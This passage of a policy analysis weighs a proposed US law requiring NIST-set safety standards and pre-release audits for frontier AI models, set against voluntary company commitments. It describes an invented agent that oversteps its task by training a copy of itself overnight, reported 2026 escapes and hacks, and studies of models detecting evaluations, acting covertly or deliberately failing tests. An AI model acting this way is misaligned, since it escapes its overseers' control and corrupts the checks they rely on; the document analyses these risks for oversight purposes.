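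Some capacity exists outside CAISI. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI program, and in July NIST announced a new evaluation platform with exclusive test data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Exclusive data helps because a model may have been trained on a public test's questions. Companies can also fill some gaps. In October Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that it produced with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST would still have to decide what score makes a model too dangerous to release.

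On this evidence, NIST could soon write good test methods for some of the dangers, probably starting with cyberattacks. It could not write and maintain binding standards for the whole list with CAISI's current funding and staff. The funding would be easier to fix, since $100 million is less than a leading developer may spend training a single model. Recruiting enough people who understand frontier models, and keeping a director, would take longer.

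### Who should decide how safe is safe enough?

The letter of 16 September 2026 from Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 19 other organizations also makes the most direct case for having the government write the standards. The signatories, who include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for a law that would empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can see what unreleased models do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments, and that companies have not been fully open about losses of control.

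ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* turns the demand into six minimum conditions. Developers may advise on the standards but must not set them alone, and government has the final authority to set and enforce them. Models must pass a substantive evaluation before release, and any decision to restrict one must follow a clear procedure. The remaining conditions concern independent checks and state law. To support these conditions, ARI alleges that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this. Even if those companies had good reasons, a limit gives the public little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes expensive.

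One argument for letting developers write their own rules, above a federal minimum, is that they know their systems best. Two companies may control the same danger in different ways, and one detailed federal rule could force both into the worse method. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for company safety frameworks follow this reasoning. ARI's own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, does too, despite the letter. Under the blueprint, each developer would write a framework covering five kinds of risk, including how it tests for each one and what result would make it act. CAISI would supply technical analysis for the federal minimum, and a regulator would make the decisions.

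ARI's blueprint and Cantwell's plan use similar terms but differ in what they would check. Cantwell wants measurable standards for AI systems, so an auditor would mainly check whether a model meets them. Under ARI's blueprint, an examiner would check whether the company's plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. ARI's method probably works better for loss of control and automated research. For cyberattacks, a common federal test makes it harder for companies to excuse poor results.

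Cruz recently said he would instead like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, Roll Call reported. He presumably meant expert assessors, not courts. The nearest detailed version is in the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent organizations to assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to "baking detailed technical standards into law", because both the models and the best safety practices keep changing. These assessors could adapt from one assessment to the next without waiting for a new rule. Their decisions would also be somewhat independent of both the company and the White House.

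But if the federal minimum is vague, the organizations judging developers end up writing the real standard case by case, and developers have every reason to look for a lenient judge. ARI thinks no healthy market for such organizations exists yet. It would eventually let accredited private verifiers check whether a company follows its framework, but only government could decide whether the framework is adequate. This is the main disagreement between ARI and King. Cantwell's position is closer to ARI's, since she leaves the level of safety to federal experts.

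### Expertise and capture

ARI concedes that developers have the deepest technical expertise. But government has a different kind of knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing environments among the things no company can replicate. OpenAI has an interest in how Washington regulates it, but it is surely right about this, and in July Cantwell based her case for federal testers on the same advantage.

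On loss of control and automated research, companies have the advantage over government because the evidence comes from inside the companies. NIST's strength is measurement, so Cantwell's plan to have it coordinate with other agencies makes sense for weapons. But NIST would need a legal right to developers' internal evidence before it could write a serious standard for the other two areas.

Depending on developers for evidence brings a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. NIST is exposed to this risk because it usually brings interested parties together and seeks consensus. A large developer can send several engineers to every meeting, while a consumer group may be unable to send one. Partnerships add to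 the problem. Meta, an AI developer, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. DualChem may still be a good test, but a government should have its own experts check it before using it to decide which models may be released.

ARI's blueprint has some sensible defenses. The regulator would use its own judgment instead of averaging what companies already do. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of the others. The minimum could never drop from one cycle to the next, although methods could change if the public stayed at least as safe. That rule would keep lobbying from gradually weakening the standards, but it could also make an early mistake hard to undo, because someone would have to prove that a cheaper method was equally safe. ARI would also restrict examiners from moving to or from the companies they examine. NIST would have to be careful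 about copying that restriction, since many of the people it most needs to hire work for those companies.

### Political interference and pace

Giving government the final say also creates a risk of political interference. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money. Both could happen, but more money wouldn't improve a regulator that can't publish unwelcome findings.

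The White House has already influenced model releases without a statute. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI. A coalition from the left and the right has since asked the administration to publish its review framework, as Stan reported. These interventions weaken the argument that Congress should avoid mandatory standards to keep politics out. A published test, with a pass mark that the Secretary of Commerce can change only through a public process, would leave a president less room for favoritism than private requests do. It wouldn't remove the risk, because the Secretary works for the president. For emergencies, ARI proposes that a federal order to halt a model should lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

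Secrecy among the agencies can also damage trust in NIST. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard. NIST withdrew the generator the next year, but many cryptographers took longer to trust the agency again. If NIST has to keep parts of an AI standard classified, it will need outside reviewers with security clearances to vouch for those parts.

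The hardest objection to answer is that NIST may be too slow. In 2016, it asked cryptographers for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. That care was justified because a hidden flaw could have exposed data around the world, but frontier developers release new models every few months. Checking products against a standard can also be slow. In *The Certification Bottleneck* (2026), the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors limited government, blames certification for delaying the government's own move to quantum-resistant encryption.

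NIST could go faster if Congress separated the parts of a standard that should change slowly from those that must change quickly. In the invented cyber example, a Commerce Department rule might set the limit on successful attacks at 1 percent, and NIST might replace the attack tasks every quarter as hackers' methods improve. But harder tasks make the same 1 percent limit stricter, so a developer that failed the new version could claim that NIST had changed the rule without public comment. Congress would have to give NIST explicit permission to update the tests this way and set limits on those updates.

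## How would compliance be checked and enforced?

Even a well-designed, up-to-date test achieves little unless someone has to run it and a bad result has consequences. Cantwell wants to make an audit a condition of selling a model, and to require continuous testing, public disclosure and incident reports for as long as people use it.

Two months before the framework, the center-left think tank Third Way made a detailed case for compulsory vetting. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles, which is the model Cantwell rejects for AI. Sexton's better argument is that the government already decides which AI models the public may use, and does it badly.

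On 12 June 2026 the administration issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. According to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had found Fable riskier than other models. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who took no part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton wants a compulsory review in which any decision to block a model is time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. The episode is good evidence that the present arrangement is arbitrary, but weaker evidence that an audit would have helped, since Fable had already been evaluated and the jailbreak still came as a surprise.

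### One model from training to release

The example of Alder, the hypothetical company with the popular AI assistant, can show how much Cantwell has left undecided. Alder finishes training a new model, Heron, in March.

The Senate Commerce Committee release describes testing as "continual review, constant oversight", so outside testers might see Heron before it is finished. That would be useful because a developer can change course more easily during training than after announcing a product. But a bill would have to specify when testing starts and whether Alder must tell the government that a training run is under way.

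In April, Alder's engineers begin using Heron to write code and plan experiments. Cantwell's prohibition applies to models that are "released", which normally means outsiders can use them. On that reading, Alder could use Heron for months to help build its successor without an audit. If internal use counted as release, Alder's engineers could not even test Heron for faults before an audit. A bill could let them test it freely but require a check before Alder gives it control of training runs or unsupervised internet access. Trials with outside customers raise the same problem. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, but they would have to wait for the audit if any outside access counted as release.

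Alder needs an auditor by May, but Cantwell does not specify who would choose the auditor or who would pay. King explains that under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire a licensed verifier of its own choice. The Commerce Department would set minimum technical qualifications for verifiers and require them to be independent of the developers that hire them. The verifier would have access to all of the developer's operations and records.

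Sexton warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps because the labs pay them. An auditor that fails Heron may lose Alder's next contract, and it would have few other clients. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and they rated many far too highly. The government could avoid most of this by collecting the fee from Alder and choosing the auditor. Alternatively, it could do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint, notes that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. The disadvantage is that government audits would give the White House more influence over release decisions.

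Several bodies would test Heron. As the committee aide suggested to Roll Call, national security experts might test it for weapons risks, and third parties for deception and escape from its test environment. Microsoft proposes a similar division, in which developers evaluate their own models, qualified third parties assess them independently, and the government tests for the most consequential risks.

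This division is sensible, but it complicates the audit. A national security agency may classify the results of its weapons tests, and an auditor without clearance would have to rely partly on the agency's word to certify Heron. If Heron failed, Alder might not learn enough to fix it. At least some auditors and some of Alder's engineers would therefore need clearances.

Cantwell's proposal sets no time limit for the audit. If Heron would add $2 billion a year to Alder's revenue, a 90-day audit would cost Alder about $490 million in lost sales, far more than any likely fee, so Alder would ask for a deadline. Congress would then have to decide whether Alder could release Heron if the deadline passed without a verdict. Allowing release would let unexamined models through when auditors were scarce, while forbidding it would keep safe models off the market. Letting the auditor extend the deadline,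 with written reasons, would reduce both problems.

### After release

Heron passes, and Alder releases it in August with a public account of its risks and safeguards. It is hard to decide how much detail this account should contain, because a warning that Heron sometimes writes malware when a user splits the request into innocent-looking parts would help criminals as well as customers. Congress could require a public summary and give auditors the complete version. The FRONTIER Act similarly gives its verifiers access to unredacted material, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

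In September, Alder trains Heron further on programming and connects it to better tools. In the invented cyber test described earlier, Heron broke into three of 50 systems during its audit. It now breaks into eight, which is above the danger threshold of five. The best rule is probably to rerun automated tests on every update and require a new audit when a result crosses a threshold or the developer weakens a safeguard. Auditing every update would prevent Alder from repairing security flaws quickly, but if updates never needed a new audit, a company could get a modest version approved and add the dangerous abilities afterwards.

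Continuous testing should reveal the change in Heron even if Alder doesn't report it. But a bill would also have to specify what happens after a bad result. By September thousands of businesses may depend on Heron, so withdrawing it immediately would also do harm. The regulator would need milder options, such as disabling one capability or limiting it to vetted users.

In November, an Alder researcher asks an agent built on Heron to raise a small model's score on a programming test, then goes home. Overnight, the agent uses idle chips to train a modified copy of itself. Someone finds the copy in the morning and deletes it.

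Alder must now decide whether this was "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which Cantwell wants developers to report. Its lawyers could argue that the agent did not act without human instruction, because the researcher gave it a task, and that nothing unsafe happened. Neither argument is absurd. A bill could avoid both by defining a reportable incident by what the agent did without permission, even if no harm followed. Near misses like this one are useful because they show what might go wrong while it is still easy to fix.

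A bill would also need a deadline for reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Alder may still hesitate to report an incident if doing so is likely to bring a fine. American aviation reduces this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA. Congress could treat developers the same way and reserve the heavy penalties for those who conceal an incident.

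### Penalties and lawsuits

The penalties are still undecided, but the committee aide said they could be civil or criminal depending on the violation. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day, suggest the possible scale. If Alder released Heron 90 days early to avoid an audit, a single continuing violation would cost it at most $90 million, while it would gain about $490 million in sales. Prosecutors might find several violations, but a company could easily treat a fine of this size as a business expense. A court order or a regulator's power to stop the release would be more effective, and Senate negotiators have discussed such a power, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

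Criminal penalties are best suited to deliberate deception, such as giving an auditor false test results. They are a bad response to an honest misjudgment about a new model, because engineers who feared prosecution for being wrong might stop writing down their doubts, and auditors need those records.

People harmed by a model could also sue. On the day Cantwell published her framework, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, proposed a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Her draft is separate from Cantwell's framework, although Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered both. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue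 Hacks* reported that senators from both parties had also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

Third parties matter because an agent can harm someone who never chose to use it. If a Heron agent working for a bank broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have no contract with Alder. In an ordinary negligence case, it would have to show that Alder was careless and that this caused the damage, and most of the evidence would be on Alder's computers. Making such cases easier to prove would give Alder a reason to guard even against dangers that no federal standard mentions.

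Lawsuits work much less well for catastrophes, because they come after the harm and a company can't pay more than it has. Birch, the invented laboratory with $10 million in annual revenue, could not compensate the victims of a pathogen that its model helped to make. Liability can therefore support audits for the dangers on Cantwell's list, but it can't replace them.

Alder would also want to know whether passing the audit protects it in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that compliance with federal rules should create no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor, would give the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint consequences. It adds that OpenAI states this only as a principle, which still has to be turned into a workable standard. American courts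 usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not as a complete defense. Under that rule, Alder would get some credit for the audit, but a jury could still hear about a danger that Alder knew of and the auditor missed.

### A precedent from encryption

NIST already helps run a scheme in which private laboratories check products against a federal standard. The standard, FIPS 140, sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the procedure:

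1. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited private laboratory.
2. The laboratory tests the module against detailed requirements and sends the results to the government with a signed recommendation.
3. Government reviewers examine the file and send comments, which may lead to more testing.
4. If the module passes a final review, it receives a certificate.

The vendor picks and pays the laboratory, much as a developer would under the FRONTIER Act, but officials make the final decision. This limits how much a lenient laboratory can help its client.

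The drawback is the time it takes. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates, gives the dates for a module used by the Go programming language. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) gives the submission date for a module from SafeLogic, an encryption company. The times below exclude the laboratory's testing.

| Module | Entered the government queue | Latest stage | Days | Source |
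|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, first version | May 2025 | Certified, April 2026 | 344 | sec-certs |
| Amazon Nitro | May 2025 | Final stage, June 2026 | 377 | sec-certs |
| Intel network controller | June 2025 | Final stage, May 2026 | 341 | sec-certs |
| Go, next version | April 2026 | Under review, mid-November 2026 | 198 so far | sec-certs |
| SafeLogic | May 2026 | Under review, late November 2026 | 189 so far | Archer |

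The queue has shortened. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing company, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 182 on 24 November 2026. Twelve of the 182 were waiting for a review to begin. Eight of those had waited less than a month, and the other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had waited eleven to sixteen months.

The Go module also shows how certification can lag behind updates. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced the certificate for the module's first version, which shipped with Go 1.24. By then Go 1.26 was out with a newer version, which had joined the queue. NIST's *Certificate #5247* is valid until April 2031, but only for the version the laboratory tested.

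FIPS 140 is a loose comparison for AI. Federal agencies need certified cryptographic modules, but a vendor can sell an uncertified one to anyone else, so a vendor that waits a year for certification loses some customers but can still launch. Encryption also has correct outputs to test against. Given the same key and message, a standard cipher must produce the same output every time, whereas an AI model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply on the tenth. Frontier developers also release far fewer models than vendors submit modules for certification.

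### Delay, auditors and large firms

The main objection to an audit before release is that it would delay useful products. NIST's record gives this objection some support, since NIST (2026) acknowledges that its reviews have historically struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. But 200 of the Go module's 344 days passed before its review began, and more reviewers could have shortened that wait without making the review less thorough.

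Backlogs also create pressure to lower the standard. In 2024, NIST cleared part of its queue with interim certificates. They lasted two years and followed a less rigorous review, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. An AI regulator with a queue of impatient developers might well do the same. It could reduce that risk by having an auditor examine Alder's security, records and procedures while Heron is still in training, which would leave mainly the tests of the finished model for the end.

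Finding qualified auditors may be harder than reducing the delay. Lawlor estimated that about 15 reviewers served the whole encryption program in 2025. In March 2026, NIST paused applications from new testing laboratories (*NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026*). More laboratories would not have helped much, because the same small group of officials still had to review every report. CAISI, with its tiny budget, would face a similar bottleneck if it had to review every AI audit.

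A rough estimate for AI is less discouraging. Five developers that each release four major models a year would need 20 audits. If each audit occupied 15 people for three months, the country would need 75 full-time auditors, plus more for updates. It could probably find them, although developers would be offering the same people higher pay. Shared tools would also reduce the work. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the ability to check AI is falling behind its capabilities and calls for public, standardized testing tools. Taylor, who now runs an AI company, set up the federal center that became CAISI. Auditors would also need some private test questions.

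Audits may also favor large firms. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the cost of FIPS 140 certification at $200,000 or more. At the $250,000 a year per expert assumed earlier for CAISI, 15 auditors for three months would cost nearly $1 million. That is negligible for Alder, and even Birch could pay it. Waiting would hurt Birch more than the fee. It has almost no income and has spent $4 billion on AI in three years, a rate of about $330 million every 90 days. OpenAI supports mandatory testing and independent assessment, but a company of its size can bear the delay more easily than most of its competitors.

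Exempting Birch would be a mistake, because its model is as capable as Alder's. The government could instead pay for audits of developers with little revenue and give them the same deadlines as everyone else. These measures would reduce Alder's advantage but not eliminate it.

### Tests that models can recognize

A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, and more auditors would not solve that problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling the two apart perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

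There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also became more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. In early 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model considerably less capable than today's, showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

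A model's ability to notice that it is being tested affects some parts of an audit more than others. Noticing a cyber test doesn't help Heron find a real flaw, although Heron could fail the test deliberately. The tests for deception and escape, which the aide suggested for third parties, are affected much more.

A bad test result is still informative. Taylor points out that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked outside systems during testing in 2026, so tests do catch some dangerous behavior. A clean result is weaker evidence, and an auditor should not treat it as proof that a model is safe.

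Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. The most direct check is to watch how the model behaves with real users after release, which is a good reason for Cantwell to want continuous testing as well as an audit. But this monitoring would require access to conversations that may contain medical records or trade secrets, so Congress would have to decide what testers may see and how long they may keep it.

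## How would mandatory standards change what developers now do voluntarily?

Frontier developers already do much of what Cantwell proposes. They test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on the results, and let government experts try some models early. If her proposal became law, much of this work would stay the same. But NIST would decide how much of it was enough, and a company could no longer lower its own standards when a competitor got ahead.

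### The voluntary system in December 2026

Company safety frameworks are the oldest part of the system. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Most use if-then rules: the company names a worrying ability, such as giving a novice real help with a pathogen, tests each new model for it, and promises certain safeguards if the model has it. This resembles the hypothetical cyber standard described earlier, except that the company chooses the threshold, the test and the pass mark, and can later change all three. California already requires the largest developers to publish such a document, and New York will from 1 January 2027, but the companies still decide most of its contents.

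Several companies also let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 with the institute that became CAISI. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI assesses the models' capabilities and security. It can tell a company about problems it finds but cannot require the company to fix them.

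President Trump built on this cooperation with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order relies on what *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls voluntary preclearance, in which developers give the government early access to a model without being legally required to. It also directs the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where companies can help find and repair software flaws, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to share safety test results, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office. Federal policy on sharing test results therefore requires less of developers now than it did in 2024.

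Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) requested the release of the review procedure, but the administration still keeps it confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the early access works.

The newest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that companies would start with internal risk reviews and then bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and that their boards would independently review the auditors'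 reports (*Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, The Hitavada, 2026).

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
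- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Part of the purpose is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is plainly a response to the summer's escapes and break-ins. The auditors arrive a month before the standards, which is a little odd. An auditor hired on 31 December could start on a company's records but would have no agreed minimum to compare them with until the end of January. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

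The Accord had a predecessor in 2023, when seven companies promised President Biden that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign (White House, 2024).

### The Accord and Cantwell's framework

Cantwell published her framework eight days after the companies signed the Accord. Both documents mention independent audits, but they differ on nearly everything that would make an audit effective.

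| Question | White House Accord | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part? | The six signatories | Every developer of a covered model |
| Who sets the standard? | The companies, for their own internal controls | NIST, with other federal agencies |
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | Undecided, but the auditor must be independent |
| Does a failed audit stop a release? | No stated effect on release | Yes: no release until an audit confirms compliance |
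| What happens to a company that withdraws? | No stated penalty | It can't withdraw while it makes covered models; penalties undecided |

Who sets the standard matters most. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Suppose Alder, the invented developer of the Heron model, adopts a control that alerts its staff only after an agent has tried to reach an outside computer a hundred times. An auditor can confirm that the alarm goes off at the hundredth attempt, but under the Accord Alder writes the standard and so decides whether the alarm should go off at the first.

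On the choice of auditor the two could end up closer than the table suggests, because Cantwell hasn't ruled out letting developers choose.

A company that leaves the Accord breaks no law. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports no stated consequences for ignoring it, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it may still influence companies because their chief executives made the promise in public beside a president who can hurt their businesses in other ways, as his administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. But this pressure depends on what the president wants, and the next one may not care about the Accord.

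Another weakness is that the voluntary commitments cover only the developers that sign them. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May but isn't among the six signatories. A new laboratory like Birch, which has a model as capable as Alder's and almost no revenue, would be covered only if it volunteered.

The Accord doesn't prevent Congress from passing a law. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and both Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord a start. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it more as if the work were finished. If Congress did act, the safety teams and auditors that the companies hire this month would give them a head start on complying.

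### Do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

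These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies do. A developer that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, even though keeping some security measures secret is sensible. Still, in most cases the researchers found promises that outsiders cannot check, which give outsiders little reason for confidence.

For its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants much stricter control of AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The panel graded companies against its own idea of good practice, which is often more demanding than the companies' promises, so the grades are better evidence of how modest those promises are than of how often companies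 break them.

A voluntary promise can lose force without anyone openly breaking it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual report on safety testing. Google said the release was experimental, and published a report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations are defensible, but in each case the company that made the promise also decided whether it applied. A statute would also have to define "release" and "frontier", and developers would surely dispute the definitions, but a regulator or a judge would settle those disputes.

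In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revision in August.

Companies have also rewritten their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model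 had crossed one of its danger thresholds.

Internal controls, the Accord's first layer, have failed at least once in a way that mattered. OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face, but executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks, according to company emails that the *New York Times* described and Duball summarizes. A safety team doesn't help much if executives can overrule it and nobody outside the company hears about the disagreement.

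This evidence does not measure how often companies break their promises, and the scoring studies predate the events of 2026. Companies have also done a lot that no federal law required, including publishing test results that embarrassed them. But their failures tend to come when keeping a promise would delay a product, which is also when the public most needs the promise kept.

### Should the system stay voluntary?

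Speed is an advantage of the Accord. If the companies meet their dates, they will have minimum standards in place about four months after signing. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of its main rules, and that period would start only after Congress had passed the bill. A developer can also tighten its test environments the day after a rival's agent escapes, without waiting for NIST to propose a change and take comments.

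The other main argument is that the science is too immature to write into law. Trump made a rough version of this argument when he said it is hard for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. Khan, who wants binding rules to work, gives better reasons to worry. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Agencies can struggle even to define an incident. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still hadn't settled which attacks were serious enough to report. The House of Representatives' AI task force published recommendations in December 2024, and by September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson described them as "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.

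This is a good argument against putting test methods in a statute. It is weaker against Cantwell's plan, in which Congress would set the duty and NIST would write and update the tests. It also applies to voluntary promises, because an unreliable test is no more reliable when a company chooses it, and the mistake may take longer to find if nobody outside checks the work. Some rules need hardly any new science. Khan thinks public disclosure is the easiest part to set up quickly, since companies already publish safety documents that Congress could use as templates.

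The first argument against a voluntary system is that competition can push developers to release models before they want to. Alder and a rival might both prefer spending three more months on testing to having everyone release early. But if Alder waits alone, it loses about $490 million in sales, on the figures used earlier, and may lose some customers for good. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early. A promise from Alder does little to change this, because it doesn't bind the rival. A law that binds both would let each wait without falling behind the other.

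The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this account well, since both companies pointed to competitors when explaining them. The sums involved have grown. According to Basu, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked share prospectus and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But an American law would relieve only part of the pressure, because it couldn't make a laboratory in China wait unless that laboratory wanted American customers.

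Voluntary commitments also carry no penalty if developers break them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, Duball reports. Developers already face some legal risk. OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no excuse, but that case began only after the damage was done.

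Much of the disagreement is about why companies weaken their promises. If the main reason is competition, a binding rule removes that pressure. If it is that nobody can measure the danger properly, a binding rule would hold companies to a test that doesn't work, or force them to stop for no good reason. Anthropic gave both explanations for its change in February, and both are probably true, for different dangers. Tests for cyberattacks are good enough to support a mandatory limit now. For loss of control, Congress would do better to start by requiring companies to report and to give outside examiners access, and let NIST add limits once it has adequate tests.

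### What OpenAI asks of Congress

OpenAI writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the full text of its June blueprint, that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". It asks Congress to require developers to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents involving deployed models, secure unreleased weights against theft, and protect employees who report dangers. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that failed to meet these requirements would face "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI doesn't specify.

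The central proposal is a compulsory government evaluation. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, classified computers, and the power to hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had the capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and CAISI could not approve or block the release. The developer would then have to publish the findings and its response to them.

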